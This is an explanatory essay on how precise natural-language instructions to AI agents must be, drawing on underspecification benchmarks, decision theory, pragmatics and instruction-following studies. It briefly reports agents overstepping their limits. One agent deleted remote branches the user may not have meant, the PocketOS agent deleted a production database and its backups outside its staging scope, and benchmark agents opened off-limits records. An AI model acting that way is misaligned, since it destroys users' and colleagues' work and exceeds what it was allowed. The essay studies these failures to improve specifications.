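# How Precise Natural-Language Task Specifications for AI Agents Must Be

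## What a task specification says and what it leaves open

A task specification is everything an AI agent receives about a task: the request, standing instructions, project files and descriptions of its tools. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, seeing the result of each action before taking the next. People use agents to edit code, sort mail, reconcile accounts and run servers, and they mostly describe the work in ordinary language. These descriptions must identify particular files, records and machines, but they rarely do so completely. Underspecification means leaving something the task depends on unsaid or open to more than one reading. Researchers now study it by giving agents the same task with a full specification and with deliberately degraded ones, then comparing the results.

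### Instructing machines in prose

People have long disputed whether to instruct machines in prose at all. Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (EWD 667), argued against the hope that machines which understood English would make programming easy. He rejected the common view that formal notation was to blame for the trouble people had with computers that carried out even obvious mistakes to the letter. He thought natural language would give the machine far more work and doubted that it would give the person any less, because communicating across an interface is itself work and a badly chosen interface adds to it on both sides. A formal text, he argued, has to follow only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in a native language. He thought the "naturalness" of ordinary language was just the ease of making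 statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He guessed that a computer science built on prose would have spent its time working its way back to a formal system.

Requirements engineering, the discipline of writing down what a software system should do, tried to make natural language more precise. Attempto Controlled English (1996) restricted English to a subset that a program could parse, but according to *FASTRIC* (2025), a paper on specifying prompts, it gave up naturalness and failed to scale. Other researchers built modelling languages for requirements, lightweight checks on requirements documents, and tools that extract formal requirements from text. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) cites much of this work. Language models trained to follow instructions later made it possible to use unrestricted English. Dijkstra had suspected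 that such machines would be as hard to build as to use. He was too pessimistic about building them, but the difficulty of using them is in one respect worse than he described. He counted it as progress that a silly mistake in a high-level programming language often produced an error message, where machine code would have given a wrong answer. A language model can fill a gap in its instructions with something plausible and carry on without producing an error message.

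### How an agent receives its task

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The language model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input (the prompt), runs its tool calls and applies permissions. When a user types a request, the harness adds it to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message with no tool call.

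In a Codex prompt, the user's request comes after a lot of other text. The prompt contains general instructions for the particular model and the name, description and parameters of every tool. A message on permissions lists the folders the agent can access and explains when it should seek approval. Optional developer instructions may follow, then user instructions that the harness gathers from several sources and orders from general to specific, then a note of the current folder. Bolin's sample request is to add an architecture diagram to "the README.md", a file name that thousands of projects share. The note about the current folder identifies which file is meant.

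A task's specification includes its tool descriptions as well as the request. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) blurred or removed parts of the specification in 48 tasks. This required editing tool descriptions and tool outputs along with the request, because any one of them could otherwise have supplied the missing information. One task involves scheduling a customer meeting, and one of its tools opens a "readiness profile". In the full version, the tool's description warns that it exposes internal account context and is unnecessary. In a blurred version, the description presents the same tool as a way to confirm the boundaries of the final submission. These descriptions would make two different specifications even if the request were identical.

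Permissions can also limit the agent, and the harness can enforce them by stopping a command from running, which a sentence in the prompt cannot do. These limits may not cover every tool. Codex's sandbox, the restricted area in which commands run, applies only to its own shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to supply their own guardrails. How often a person sees an action before it happens depends on the mode. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from confirmation of every action to full autonomy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, model-based classifiers take over most of that reviewing. Auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team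 plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), though Anthropic's *Permission modes* notes that the built-in default on older versions is still manual approval.

### One request, taken apart

Suppose a programmer types "delete the old release branch". Most programmers use Git to keep the history of their code. Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* explains that a branch is a movable pointer to a saved snapshot of the project and lets work continue separately from the main line. By common convention, a release branch holds the code of one published version.

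Huang and colleagues sort task information by the part it plays, wherever in the specification it appears. The goal is the result wanted. The context is the objects, inputs and surroundings needed to produce it. The limits (their word is "constraints") are the rules on what the agent may do, what needs approval and what it must preserve. Sorted this way, the request looks thin:

| | What the words supply | What they leave open |
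|---|---|---|
| Goal | A branch should cease to exist | Whether it should go from the user's own machine, from the shared server, or from both |
| Context | The branch has to do with a release, and it is old | Which repository, and which branch if several fit |
| Limits | Nothing | Whether the agent may discard unmerged work or touch anything that colleagues use |

The agent can fill in some of the right-hand column by inspecting its environment. The current folder normally shows which repository the user means, and one command lists the branches. Inspection helps much less with limits, because a repository seldom records what its owner would tolerate. Git's manual gives two options for deleting a branch. `-d` works only if the current line of work already contains the branch's changes, and `-D` deletes the branch regardless. The request is compatible with either. Sometimes the harness sets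 a limit that the user never mentioned. The default rules of Claude Code's auto mode, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, classify deleting remote branches as destructive.

For a standard of what it would take to leave nothing open, one can turn to the formal tradition. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a language in which programmers write only specifications and a language model writes the program. Let *pre(x)* stand for the conditions on an input *x*, and *q(x, o)* for the specification's verdict that *o* is an acceptable output for *x*. The specification is unambiguous when

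$$\forall x, o_1, o_2:\; pre(x) \land q(x,o_1) \land q(x,o_2) \Rightarrow o_1 = o_2$$

In words, any two acceptable outputs for the same input must be the same. A second condition requires that at least one acceptable output exist, which rules out contradictory specifications. The maximum of a list can be specified in two lines: the result is a member of the list, and no member exceeds it. The branch request fails the test because one agent could remove the branch from the laptop and another from the server, and both results would fit the wording. A specification is complete only with respect to the properties someone chose to consider. Even Djinnlang leaves the program's speed to the model, and Henniger and colleagues acknowledge that slow code can itself be a hazard.

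### Ambiguity, vagueness and omission

The request falls short of that standard in more than one way, and each needs a different fix. One problem is ambiguous wording, which has two or more distinct readings. "The old release branch" can mean the release branch that is old or the branch belonging to the old release. In a project whose current version is 3, where version 1 still receives security fixes and the branch for version 2 has been untouched for a year, the first reading points to version 2 and the second to version 1. "Delete" could also mean deleting the local copy or the shared one. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, matched a pattern against them and issued a delete, although the user may have meant only the local ones. A person can settle an ambiguity by choosing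 between the readings, provided that somebody has noticed there is more than one.

"Old" poses a different problem because it is vague, meaning it has no sharp boundary. A branch from three years ago is old and one from yesterday is not, but nothing in the repository determines when a branch becomes old, so an agent can't find the cutoff by reading the commits. Somebody has to choose a cutoff or name the branch instead.

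A specification can also omit a point entirely. The request doesn't mention unmerged work, so neither the user rereading it nor the agent parsing it sees anything to question. The model then follows its default. Omission seems on the whole to do more damage than vagueness, since success fell further in Huang and colleagues' experiments when they removed information than when they made it vague.

Researchers draw these distinctions differently. Huang and colleagues use only ambiguity and missingness, and some of the requests they call ambiguous are at least as vague as they are ambiguous. In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file, and the ambiguous version is to pick "a suitable summary" of it, a phrase with no definite set of readings. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups ambiguity, vagueness and unclear reference together as flaws of expression, with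 separate categories for missing or muddled parameters, intentions that an agent cannot recover from the wording, and false premises. The branch request may well contain a false premise, because "the" implies that exactly one branch fits, and the repository may have none or several.

That last problem concerns binding, the step that determines which object a word or phrase refers to. In their benchmark, Ji and colleagues vary how clearly instructions identify their target, from naming a unique object to using phrases such as "the old one" that match several candidates. The usual remedy is an identifier, a string that names exactly one object in a given system, such as the full name of a local branch within a single repository.

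### Completion, compliance and success

An agent can finish a job and still do it wrongly. Huang and colleagues score completion and compliance separately, and success requires both. A run is complete if the required files or final state exist and the agent took the required steps, and compliant if the agent kept within the limits. In one recorded run of a task to set access permissions on a directory, the agent carried out the whole workflow and produced the right file, but it also opened an access profile and an audit packet that were off limits, so the run counts as complete but unsuccessful. In another run, the agent broke no rule but skipped the validation step, so the run was compliant but incomplete. A run in which the agent stops to ask a necessary question also counts as compliant but incomplete, even if the agent was right to stop.

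Huang and colleagues apply the full set of limits to every run, including runs in which the agent never saw the limit it broke. This would be harsh as a verdict on the agent, but it seems right as a measure of what the user ends up with, since a colleague whose work has vanished is no better off because nobody mentioned the limit. In the branch example, an agent that force-deletes the correct branch along with a week of unmerged changes has completed the task and may have broken a limit that the user took for granted. Deleting the wrong branch is worse, yet a crude score could still give the agent credit for having "done something", as Ji and colleagues put it. They compare the state of the environment before and after the run, and check separately for the intended change, for changes to the wrong object and for actions broader than the task needed.

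Scoring of this kind would be excessive for a chatbot. If a chatbot misreads a question, the user can read the wrong answer and discard it. An agent may have changed many files, accounts or servers before the user reads its closing message. Permission prompts let the user review actions before they run, but a user who approves 93% of prompts may not be reading them closely. Ji and colleagues describe the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. It deleted the company's production database and the backups of its storage volumes, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. The user had meant the agent to stay within staging, but the instruction did not enforce that limit.

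But the loop also lets an agent inspect before it acts. It can list the branches, see which ones hold unmerged work and discover that only one candidate exists, without asking the user. Some wrong actions also do little harm. Anthropic graded real Claude Code sessions for harm on a scale where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible damage across a whole company scores 10. Deleting a local branch by mistake would probably score near the bottom, since a branch is only a pointer and anyone who still has the snapshot's identifier can usually recreate it. The same five words could also have led the agent to delete a branch on the shared server that held the only copy of a colleague's work, which would score much higher.

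## How much precision a task needs

"Delete the old release branch" may be sensible in one repository and reckless in another, so whether it is precise enough depends on more than its wording. The formal test in *Djinnlang* requires any two acceptable outputs to be the same, which would rule out most requests that work well. For example, someone who asks for an architecture diagram would be happy with many different diagrams.

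It helps to start from what the agent might do. Write $u$ for the instruction and $k$ for the context in which the agent reads it. Together they give each possible outcome $o$ some probability, $P(o \mid u, k)$. If $A$ is the set of outcomes the user would accept, the chance of getting one of them is

$$p = \sum_{o \in A} P(o \mid u, k)$$

An instruction is precise enough when $p$ is high enough for the stakes. More specific words can raise $p$, but so can a note in the project files or a more capable agent. A user who accepts a wider range of outcomes can use fewer words.

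### Counting what the words leave open

*Production, comprehension, and synthesis* quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who described a message as "one selected from a set of possible messages". On this view, a signal only has to let the receiver distinguish the intended message from the others. Information theorists measure the information needed to do this in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates.

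Suppose the repository has 16 branches and, before the user types anything, each is equally likely to be the target. Identifying the target takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. If eight of the branches are release branches, the word "release" supplies one bit. If four of those eight are old, "old" supplies another (assuming for now that "old" has a sharp boundary). No other words in the sentence narrow the choice, so two bits are still missing.

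Context can narrow the choice further. Say the project's notes record that support for version 2 ended last week. That might give version 2's branch a probability of 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each. The remaining uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H = -0.85\log_2 0.85 - 3 \times 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.85 \text{ bits}$$

This figure matches the probability only by coincidence. The notes supplied about 1.15 bits, more than either word did. Without them, an agent reading the same sentence would have had a one-in-four chance.

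Entropy measures uncertainty about which branch the user meant, which isn't quite what the user cares about. Suppose the user would be equally happy to have one of the other three branches removed instead. Then $p$ rises from 0.85 to 0.90, but the entropy doesn't change. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) similarly object that an agent that chooses questions to reduce uncertainty may rate a question highly even if the answer has no bearing on the task.

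### When a guess is good enough

An agent that guesses will be wrong with probability $1 - p$. Let $L$ be the loss if it is wrong and $c$ the cost of settling the doubt beforehand. Guessing costs $(1 - p) \times L$ on average, and settling the doubt costs $c$ whatever the answer turns out to be. So the agent should guess only if

$$(1 - p) \times L < c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

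Suppose answering a question takes the user five minutes. If a backup exists and restoring the branch after a wrong guess would take 20 minutes, guessing loses less time on average than asking when $p$, the probability that the guess is right, is above 0.75. At 0.85 the expected loss is three minutes, so the agent should go ahead. If the branch holds the only copy of 2,000 minutes of work, most of a working week, $p$ has to be above 0.9975. Guessing at 0.85 would then lose 300 minutes on average to save five. The same instruction, with the same probabilities, is therefore precise enough only when the backup exists.

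Asking the user is often the slowest way to settle a doubt, while an agent can inspect the repository in a few seconds. The table shows how high $p$ must be before guessing is better than checking.

| Cost of settling the doubt | Wrong guess costs 20 minutes | Wrong guess costs 2,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (asking the user) | 0.75 | 0.9975 |
| 6 seconds (running a command) | 0.995 | 0.99995 |

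When an agent can answer a question by running a command, guessing rarely makes sense, even if a mistake would do little harm. Users also weigh the effort of being precise against the harm of a mistake when they write a task. Adding the branch's full name takes them seconds if they remember it and perhaps minutes if they have to look it up.

The inequality is a special case of a standard rule in decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define the value of a question as the expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer minus that of the best action now. Their agent asks only if this value exceeds a penalty for burdening the user. If a right action is worth 0, a wrong one is worth $-L$ and the answer removes all doubt, the value is $(1 - p) \times L$. They argue that a fixed confidence threshold for asking is brittle because confidence doesn't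 reflect what is at risk. One of their tests mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14 and the best fixed threshold scored 11.49.

The simple version treats every mistake as equally bad, which is easy to correct by weighting each mistake by the time it would lose. Suppose one of the three unlikely branches holds that week of work and the other two have backups. The expected loss from guessing is then $0.05 \times 2{,}000 + 0.10 \times 20 = 102$ minutes, and 100 of those minutes come from an outcome with a 5% chance.

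It also assumes that the answer is right. A user relying on memory may wrongly confirm that version 2 is the one to delete. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, adds a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ that the answer is wrong. An agent that asks and acts on the answer alone then has an expected loss of $c + \varepsilon L$, and the threshold drops to $1 - \varepsilon - c/L$. If users gave the wrong answer 2% of the time, the expected loss from asking about the irreplaceable branch would be 45 minutes instead of five, still far less than from a guess at 0.85. The 2% is only an illustration, and *CAPTURE* offers no evidence on how accurate real answers are.

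$L$ is small when the user can quickly fix a mistake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent accounts for this by comparing asking now with acting now and being corrected later. When corrections were easy, the agent often calculated that asking had no benefit. Acting without asking suits a draft email, which the user reads before sending, much better than a deletion on a shared server.

### Many open choices in one task

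Few tasks leave only one thing open. An agent writing a monthly sales report may have to choose the date range, the currency, the treatment of refunds and half a dozen other details. If there are ten such choices, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.95, and the report is useful only if all ten are right, then

$$p = 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

For the whole report to reach 0.95, each choice would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula: the probability that all $N$ steps succeed is $(1 - \varepsilon)^N$ if each fails with probability $\varepsilon$. The formula applies only if every step has to succeed and the failures are independent.

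Spelling out all ten choices gives the agent ten instructions to follow, and it may miss some. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the same writing tasks with one to ten compatible rules, such as including a certain word or using only lower case, and checked the results with a program. The models mostly followed any single rule, but they satisfied all the rules together less often as the number rose. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the pattern has lasted. In *SWE-IF* (2025), most leading models scored below 50 on coding tasks with three or more instructions, where a task counted only if the model followed every one. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), none of five models wrote an essay that followed all 80 of its rules, most of which required or banned particular words.

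That last result is less bad than it sounds, because a model that followed each rule independently 94% of the time would follow all 80 in fewer than 1% of essays. Long lists of banned words are also unusual specifications, and all three experiments measured how well models follow stated rules, not how well they fill gaps. Still, every added sentence gives the agent another chance to make a mistake. It makes sense to specify the choices where a wrong guess is both likely and serious, and to leave choices like the report's font to the agent.

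Real choices are seldom independent. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests whether teams can work out a way to communicate so that they cut the right wires. In small samples (nine attempts per model at each version of the task), teams succeeded 79% of the time when they had to make one cut and 52% when they had to make five. If the cuts had been independent, the rate for five would have been 31%. They did better because a team that got its first cut right could use the same method for the rest. Similarly, an agent that correctly works out which currency the finance team uses will get it right on every page.

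If all ten choices in the sales report depend on whether "last month" means the calendar month or the past 30 days, the chance of getting all ten right is the chance of reading that phrase correctly, and a misreading makes all ten wrong. Dependence between choices makes complete success more likely than the formula predicts, but concentrates the errors in a few very bad runs.

### Unknown probabilities and losses

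Nobody involved knows $p$, because the user knows roughly which outcomes are acceptable but can't see how the model will read the sentence, and the model has no access to the user's list of acceptable outcomes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had to approximate nearly everything in their calculation, using a language model for each step. The model proposes a handful of intentions, since the possible intentions behind a request are too many to list. It then scores how well each one fits the conversation, since there may be no trustworthy estimate of its prior probability. It also estimates how satisfied the user would be, since the agent can't observe that.

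If the user's real intention isn't in the handful, the agent can calculate a $p$ close to 1 when the true value is close to 0. Omissions are especially likely to cause this. An agent that never considers unmerged work will divide its probability among four branches and give none to the possibility that the user would object to deleting any of them.

Users also can't tell from ordinary experience whether an agent meets a high threshold. A $p$ of 0.9975 means one mistake in 400 attempts. An agent that is right only 98% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of making 50 deletions without a mistake, so a user who has seen 50 correct deletions has learned very little about whether the agent is good enough for the irreplaceable branch.

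Losses are also hard to quantify. There is no agreed way to convert a colleague's lost week into minutes, and some of the damage may be to a customer the user has never met. But the rule seldom requires an exact figure. With $p$ at 0.85 and a question that takes five minutes, the break-even loss is about 33 minutes. A lost week is clearly worse than that, and a misnamed scratch file clearly isn't. It is harder to know that a loss of that size is possible at all. The inequality is therefore more useful for separating decisions that obviously need checking from those that obviously don't than for computing an answer in between. Where a mistake would do serious damage, the practical course is to settle the doubt without estimating $p$.

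### Why short instructions work between people

Colleagues give each other instructions this short all day, mostly without trouble. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, described how a listener can get more from a remark than its words mean. He proposed that people in conversation generally follow a cooperative principle, contributing what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Its more specific maxims are to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say only what one believes and has evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and avoid obscurity, ambiguity and long-windedness (manner). In his analogy for quantity, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Grice framed the maxims around exchanging information, and added that the scheme needed widening to cover directing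 what other people do.

A listener who assumes that the speaker is following Grice's maxims can work out what the speaker left unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says that the car is low on petrol and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver concludes that it is probably open. The speaker can cancel this implication by adding "but I don't know whether it is open". Similarly, a colleague who hears "the old release branch" assumes that the speaker thought those words were enough to identify the branch, and looks for one that they would single out.

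Unneeded detail can mislead for the same reason. Grice wasn't sure that saying too much broke any rule, but he noticed that hearers may assume the extra detail has a point. A colleague told to delete the branch "and leave the tests alone" will wonder what the deletion has to do with the tests.

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned this kind of reasoning into a model that makes numerical predictions. Their approach grew into the Rational Speech Acts framework, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) present as three steps in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*. Let $s$ be the thing the speaker has in mind and $u$ the words, and let $T(u,s)$ be 1 if the words are true of the thing and 0 otherwise.

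$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, T(u,s)$$

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,(\log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u))\big)$$

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, S_1(u \mid s)$$

The literal listener $L_0$ rules out whatever the words don't fit and weighs the rest by the prior probabilities $P(s)$. The speaker $S_1$ prefers words that would lead this listener to the right thing, with a penalty $C(u)$ for long or awkward wording, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker prefers the better choice. The pragmatic listener $L_1$ infers which thing would have led such a speaker to choose these words.

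Suppose a speaker can use one word to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. All words take equal effort, and $\alpha$ is 1. On hearing "blue", the literal listener assigns a probability of 0.5 to each blue object. A speaker who means the circle says "circle" two times in three, because it fits nothing else, and "blue" one time in three. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. The pragmatic listener compares one half with one third and assigns 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle. The word "blue" is no more precise than before, but the listener has learned something from the fact that the speaker didn't say "circle". Prior expectations can outweigh this evidence, and the circle remains the better guess if it was more than one and a half times as likely as the blue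 square to begin with.

Frank and Goodman tested their model on 745 people recruited online. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for an object. A second group heard that the speaker had used an unknown word and bet on which object it referred to. These bets measured how much each object stood out by itself. A third group bet on the object after hearing a real word. The model's predictions correlated with the bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The listener correlation was 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100. How much an object stood out, taken alone, predicted the listeners' bets poorly, with a correlation of 0.19.

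The games were very small, and people outside them fit the framework less neatly. *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports critics' objection that the framework credits speakers with too much rationality. People often mention a colour that the listener doesn't need, according to *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization*, though the extra word may help the listener find the object in a crowded scene. Researchers have applied the framework to instruction following, but it assumes a known, fixed set of things the speaker might have said, as *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) notes, and a user typing to an agent has no such set.

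The more serious difficulty for agents is that the user and the agent must be considering the same objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) identifies two conditions in the cases Grice analysed, that the parties are communicating to reach a shared goal and that they know they are. Inferring meaning from a choice of words also requires both parties to know the same alternatives. A user who remembers only one old release branch has no reason to name its version. If the agent finds four and infers something from the absence of "version 1", it is relying on a choice the user never made. Colleagues who have worked on the same project for a year can leave out a great deal because they would list the same candidates, but a user and an agent may share only the project files.

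### Why no specification covers every case

Even with common knowledge, a specification will leave out some cases. Economists and legal scholars have long studied this problem in contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI. A complete contingent contract would set the reward for every action in every state of the world. People can't foresee every state, and covering the ones they do foresee takes effort that may not be worthwhile. Some conditions are impossible to describe unambiguously or to verify afterwards. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. A seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, for example, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

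Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same reasons apply to reward functions, the scoring rules for how good each of an AI system's actions is in each situation. They discuss an example in which a robot earns rewards for moving boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A person paid by the box would walk around it. The person's written contract doesn't mention vases either, but law and custom add implied terms, and the worker expects to pay for breakages, lose future work or at least feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI with human values will need to draw on outside norms like these. They doubt that designers could write the norms into the reward function, because the right action depends so much on the situation. For example, breaking the vase wouldn't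 matter if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, unless the vase was sacred to those patients.

An instruction for a bounded task can still be good enough if it makes an acceptable outcome likely enough, which takes much less than completeness. A reward function has to work in every situation the system will ever meet, but an agent deletes a given branch once, in a repository it can inspect. The economists' point about drafting costs is another form of the threshold rule. A contingency deserves a sentence if its probability times its loss exceeds the time it takes to write the sentence. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing an hour because a colleague is uploading to the branch at that moment is an expected loss of less than four seconds, so the user can ignore it. A one-in-twenty chance of destroying a week of unmerged work is an expected loss of 100 minutes, which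 justifies adding "only if it's merged".

The argument does count against trying to list every limit. Any list will omit contingencies that nobody thought of, and nobody can estimate how likely those are. Protection against them has to come from outside the request, for example from permissions in the harness. It can also come from an agent that stops when it finds something unexpected, much as parties to a contract plan to renegotiate when they know more. The argument is also stronger for larger tasks. An agent told to keep a repository tidy for the next six months will meet many situations that its user never pictured, and its instructions start to resemble the reward functions that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss.

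Their robot had only its reward function to go on. A language model has learned from a great deal of text by people who walk around vases, so it may supply many implied terms unprompted. It is less reliable where the norms are local. Some teams delete a release branch as soon as support ends and others keep them all, and a model can't tell which kind of team it is working for from general knowledge of how programmers work.

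## What models supply when the instruction is silent

An agent with no rule about old release branches will still either delete them or keep them. A model's default is what it does about a point the specification leaves out. Users rely on defaults constantly, mostly without noticing. People who ask for a product description don't specify that it should have a beginning and an end, because models write it that way anyway. A default causes trouble when the user cares about the point and would have chosen differently.

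### Where defaults come from

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing and code. When its instructions leave a choice open, it tends to continue as similar texts usually do, so it lays out code and names variables in familiar ways. This tendency can also cause errors. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), a study of programming problems, some technical terms and variable names led models to reproduce a memorised solution that was wrong for the problem, while vaguer words produced correct code.

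Post-training, in which developers turn this text predictor into an assistant, adds more habits. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, recounts how researchers made InstructGPT, an early assistant model, by training GPT-3 on answers that people had written and then on people's ratings. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Raters judge the whole answer, including features the prompt didn't specify. If they regularly prefer answers that open with a summary, the model learns to open with one.

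The harness also sets defaults through its standing instructions, which users usually can't edit, as Huang, Que and colleagues note in *Harness-IF* (2026). The same model may therefore have different defaults in different products.

All these sources favour what suits most people most of the time. That works well for conventions that apply to nearly every answer, but less well for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. For example, almost everyone who asks for travel advice wants a readable answer, but only some need a visa. To mention the visa unprompted, the model has to detect that the trip crosses a border, connect this to entry rules that may apply, and predict that the user would want a reminder. Local customs, such as a team's practice on old release branches, are even harder for a model to supply.

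### How often the defaults are right

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that nobody has stated. They compiled 20 requirements for each of three tasks (giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code). Some came from developers' published prompts. A language model proposed the rest, by brainstorming or by looking for faults in sample answers, and people selected the ones they thought important. The requirements for travel advice include a friendly tone, follow-up questions about the user's preferences, and warnings about weather that might disrupt the plans.

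Each prompt stated only ten of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often. They built an automated validator for each requirement, either a short program or a language model following a checking plan. On a sample of answers, the language-model validators agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement with at least 98% accuracy. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones. The format figure is rough, since only five of the 60 requirements concerned format. The conditional figure is based on 24 requirements and is probably too high, because the language-model validators counted a requirement as met whenever its condition didn't apply. Stating a requirement raised accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average and by as much as 93.1.

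Developers seem to be poor judges of what a prompt needs to state. Models met 65.2% of the requirements in published prompts without being told to. Only 14.3% of the requirements were conditional, so the developers had seldom covered the special cases that models tend to miss.

Defaults also shift between prompts and model versions, so behavior that a developer saw in testing may not last. Accuracy varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when a requirement was unstated as when it was stated. When a newer model version replaced an older one, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points of accuracy, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely between its May and August 2024 versions to write product descriptions that were easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this.

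The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and they wrote single answers rather than taking actions as an agent would. Huang, Que and colleagues tested 12 newer models as coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They ran tasks with a rule removed to see what the agents did by default. Where they lacked such evidence, they used their judgement to decide whether a rule opposed the default. They then stated the rules and measured compliance. Explicit instructions did not fully override the defaults. Every model followed the rules that opposed its usual behaviour less often than it followed rules overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Just over half of the verdicts concerned opposing rules, so the average gap between those and the remaining rules works out at about 12 points.

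A language model helped decide 87% of those verdicts, so individual scores may be wrong, but the gap had the same direction for all 12 models. Huang, Que and colleagues measured how well models follow stated rules that go against their habits, not how often models guess unstated rules, so the experiment doesn't update the 41.1% figure.

Running a request several times and looking for disagreement may not reveal its gaps. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) collected ten programs from a model for each of a set of short Python problems with information missing. All ten programs behaved identically for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the problems, depending on the model and the version of the problems. Models often missed the intended meaning of these problems, so ten matching programs may all share the same mistake.

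### Why stating everything doesn't work

Stating every requirement to avoid omissions can cause other mistakes, because models tend to follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one stated. With 19 stated together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. The drop was much larger for some requirements. GPT-4o's accuracy at using analogies and examples when it explained code fell by 81.3 points, although that requirement didn't obviously conflict with any other.

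Newer models can keep track of far longer lists, at least of simple instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given all 500. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports a repeat of the test in May 2026. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the required words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro started dropping words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of them at 5,000. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, concluded that long instruction files had become practical, but cautioned that including words is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction.

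*Prompt Design at Scale*, from two months later, reports much weaker results for the same generation of models. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. IFScale gives credit for each word, so a report that contains 495 of its 500 required words scores 99%, while *Prompt Design at Scale* counts an essay as a failure if it breaks a single rule. The essays also had to meet rules on length, number of paragraphs and forbidden words, which are harder to combine than a list of words to include.

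Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 14 models between one and 12 constraints on a piece of text and checked the results with programs. Failures were nearly independent, so they compounded roughly as the earlier formula predicts, and models stopped being reliable beyond five or six constraints at once. As constraints were added, compliance fell 2.4 times faster for constraints on relations within the text than for constraints on individual words. IFScale uses only constraints on words, so it probably overstates how well models follow instructions.

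Real agent specifications mix many kinds of instruction. AgentIF, one of the earlier tests in Kutomanov's survey, used instructions from working agent applications. The best model followed every instruction in fewer than 30% of cases, and models did worst with tool descriptions and complicated structures such as conditional rules. Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant rule when it is needed. In another test Kutomanov describes, repeating all the requirements at the end of a long conversation raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points.

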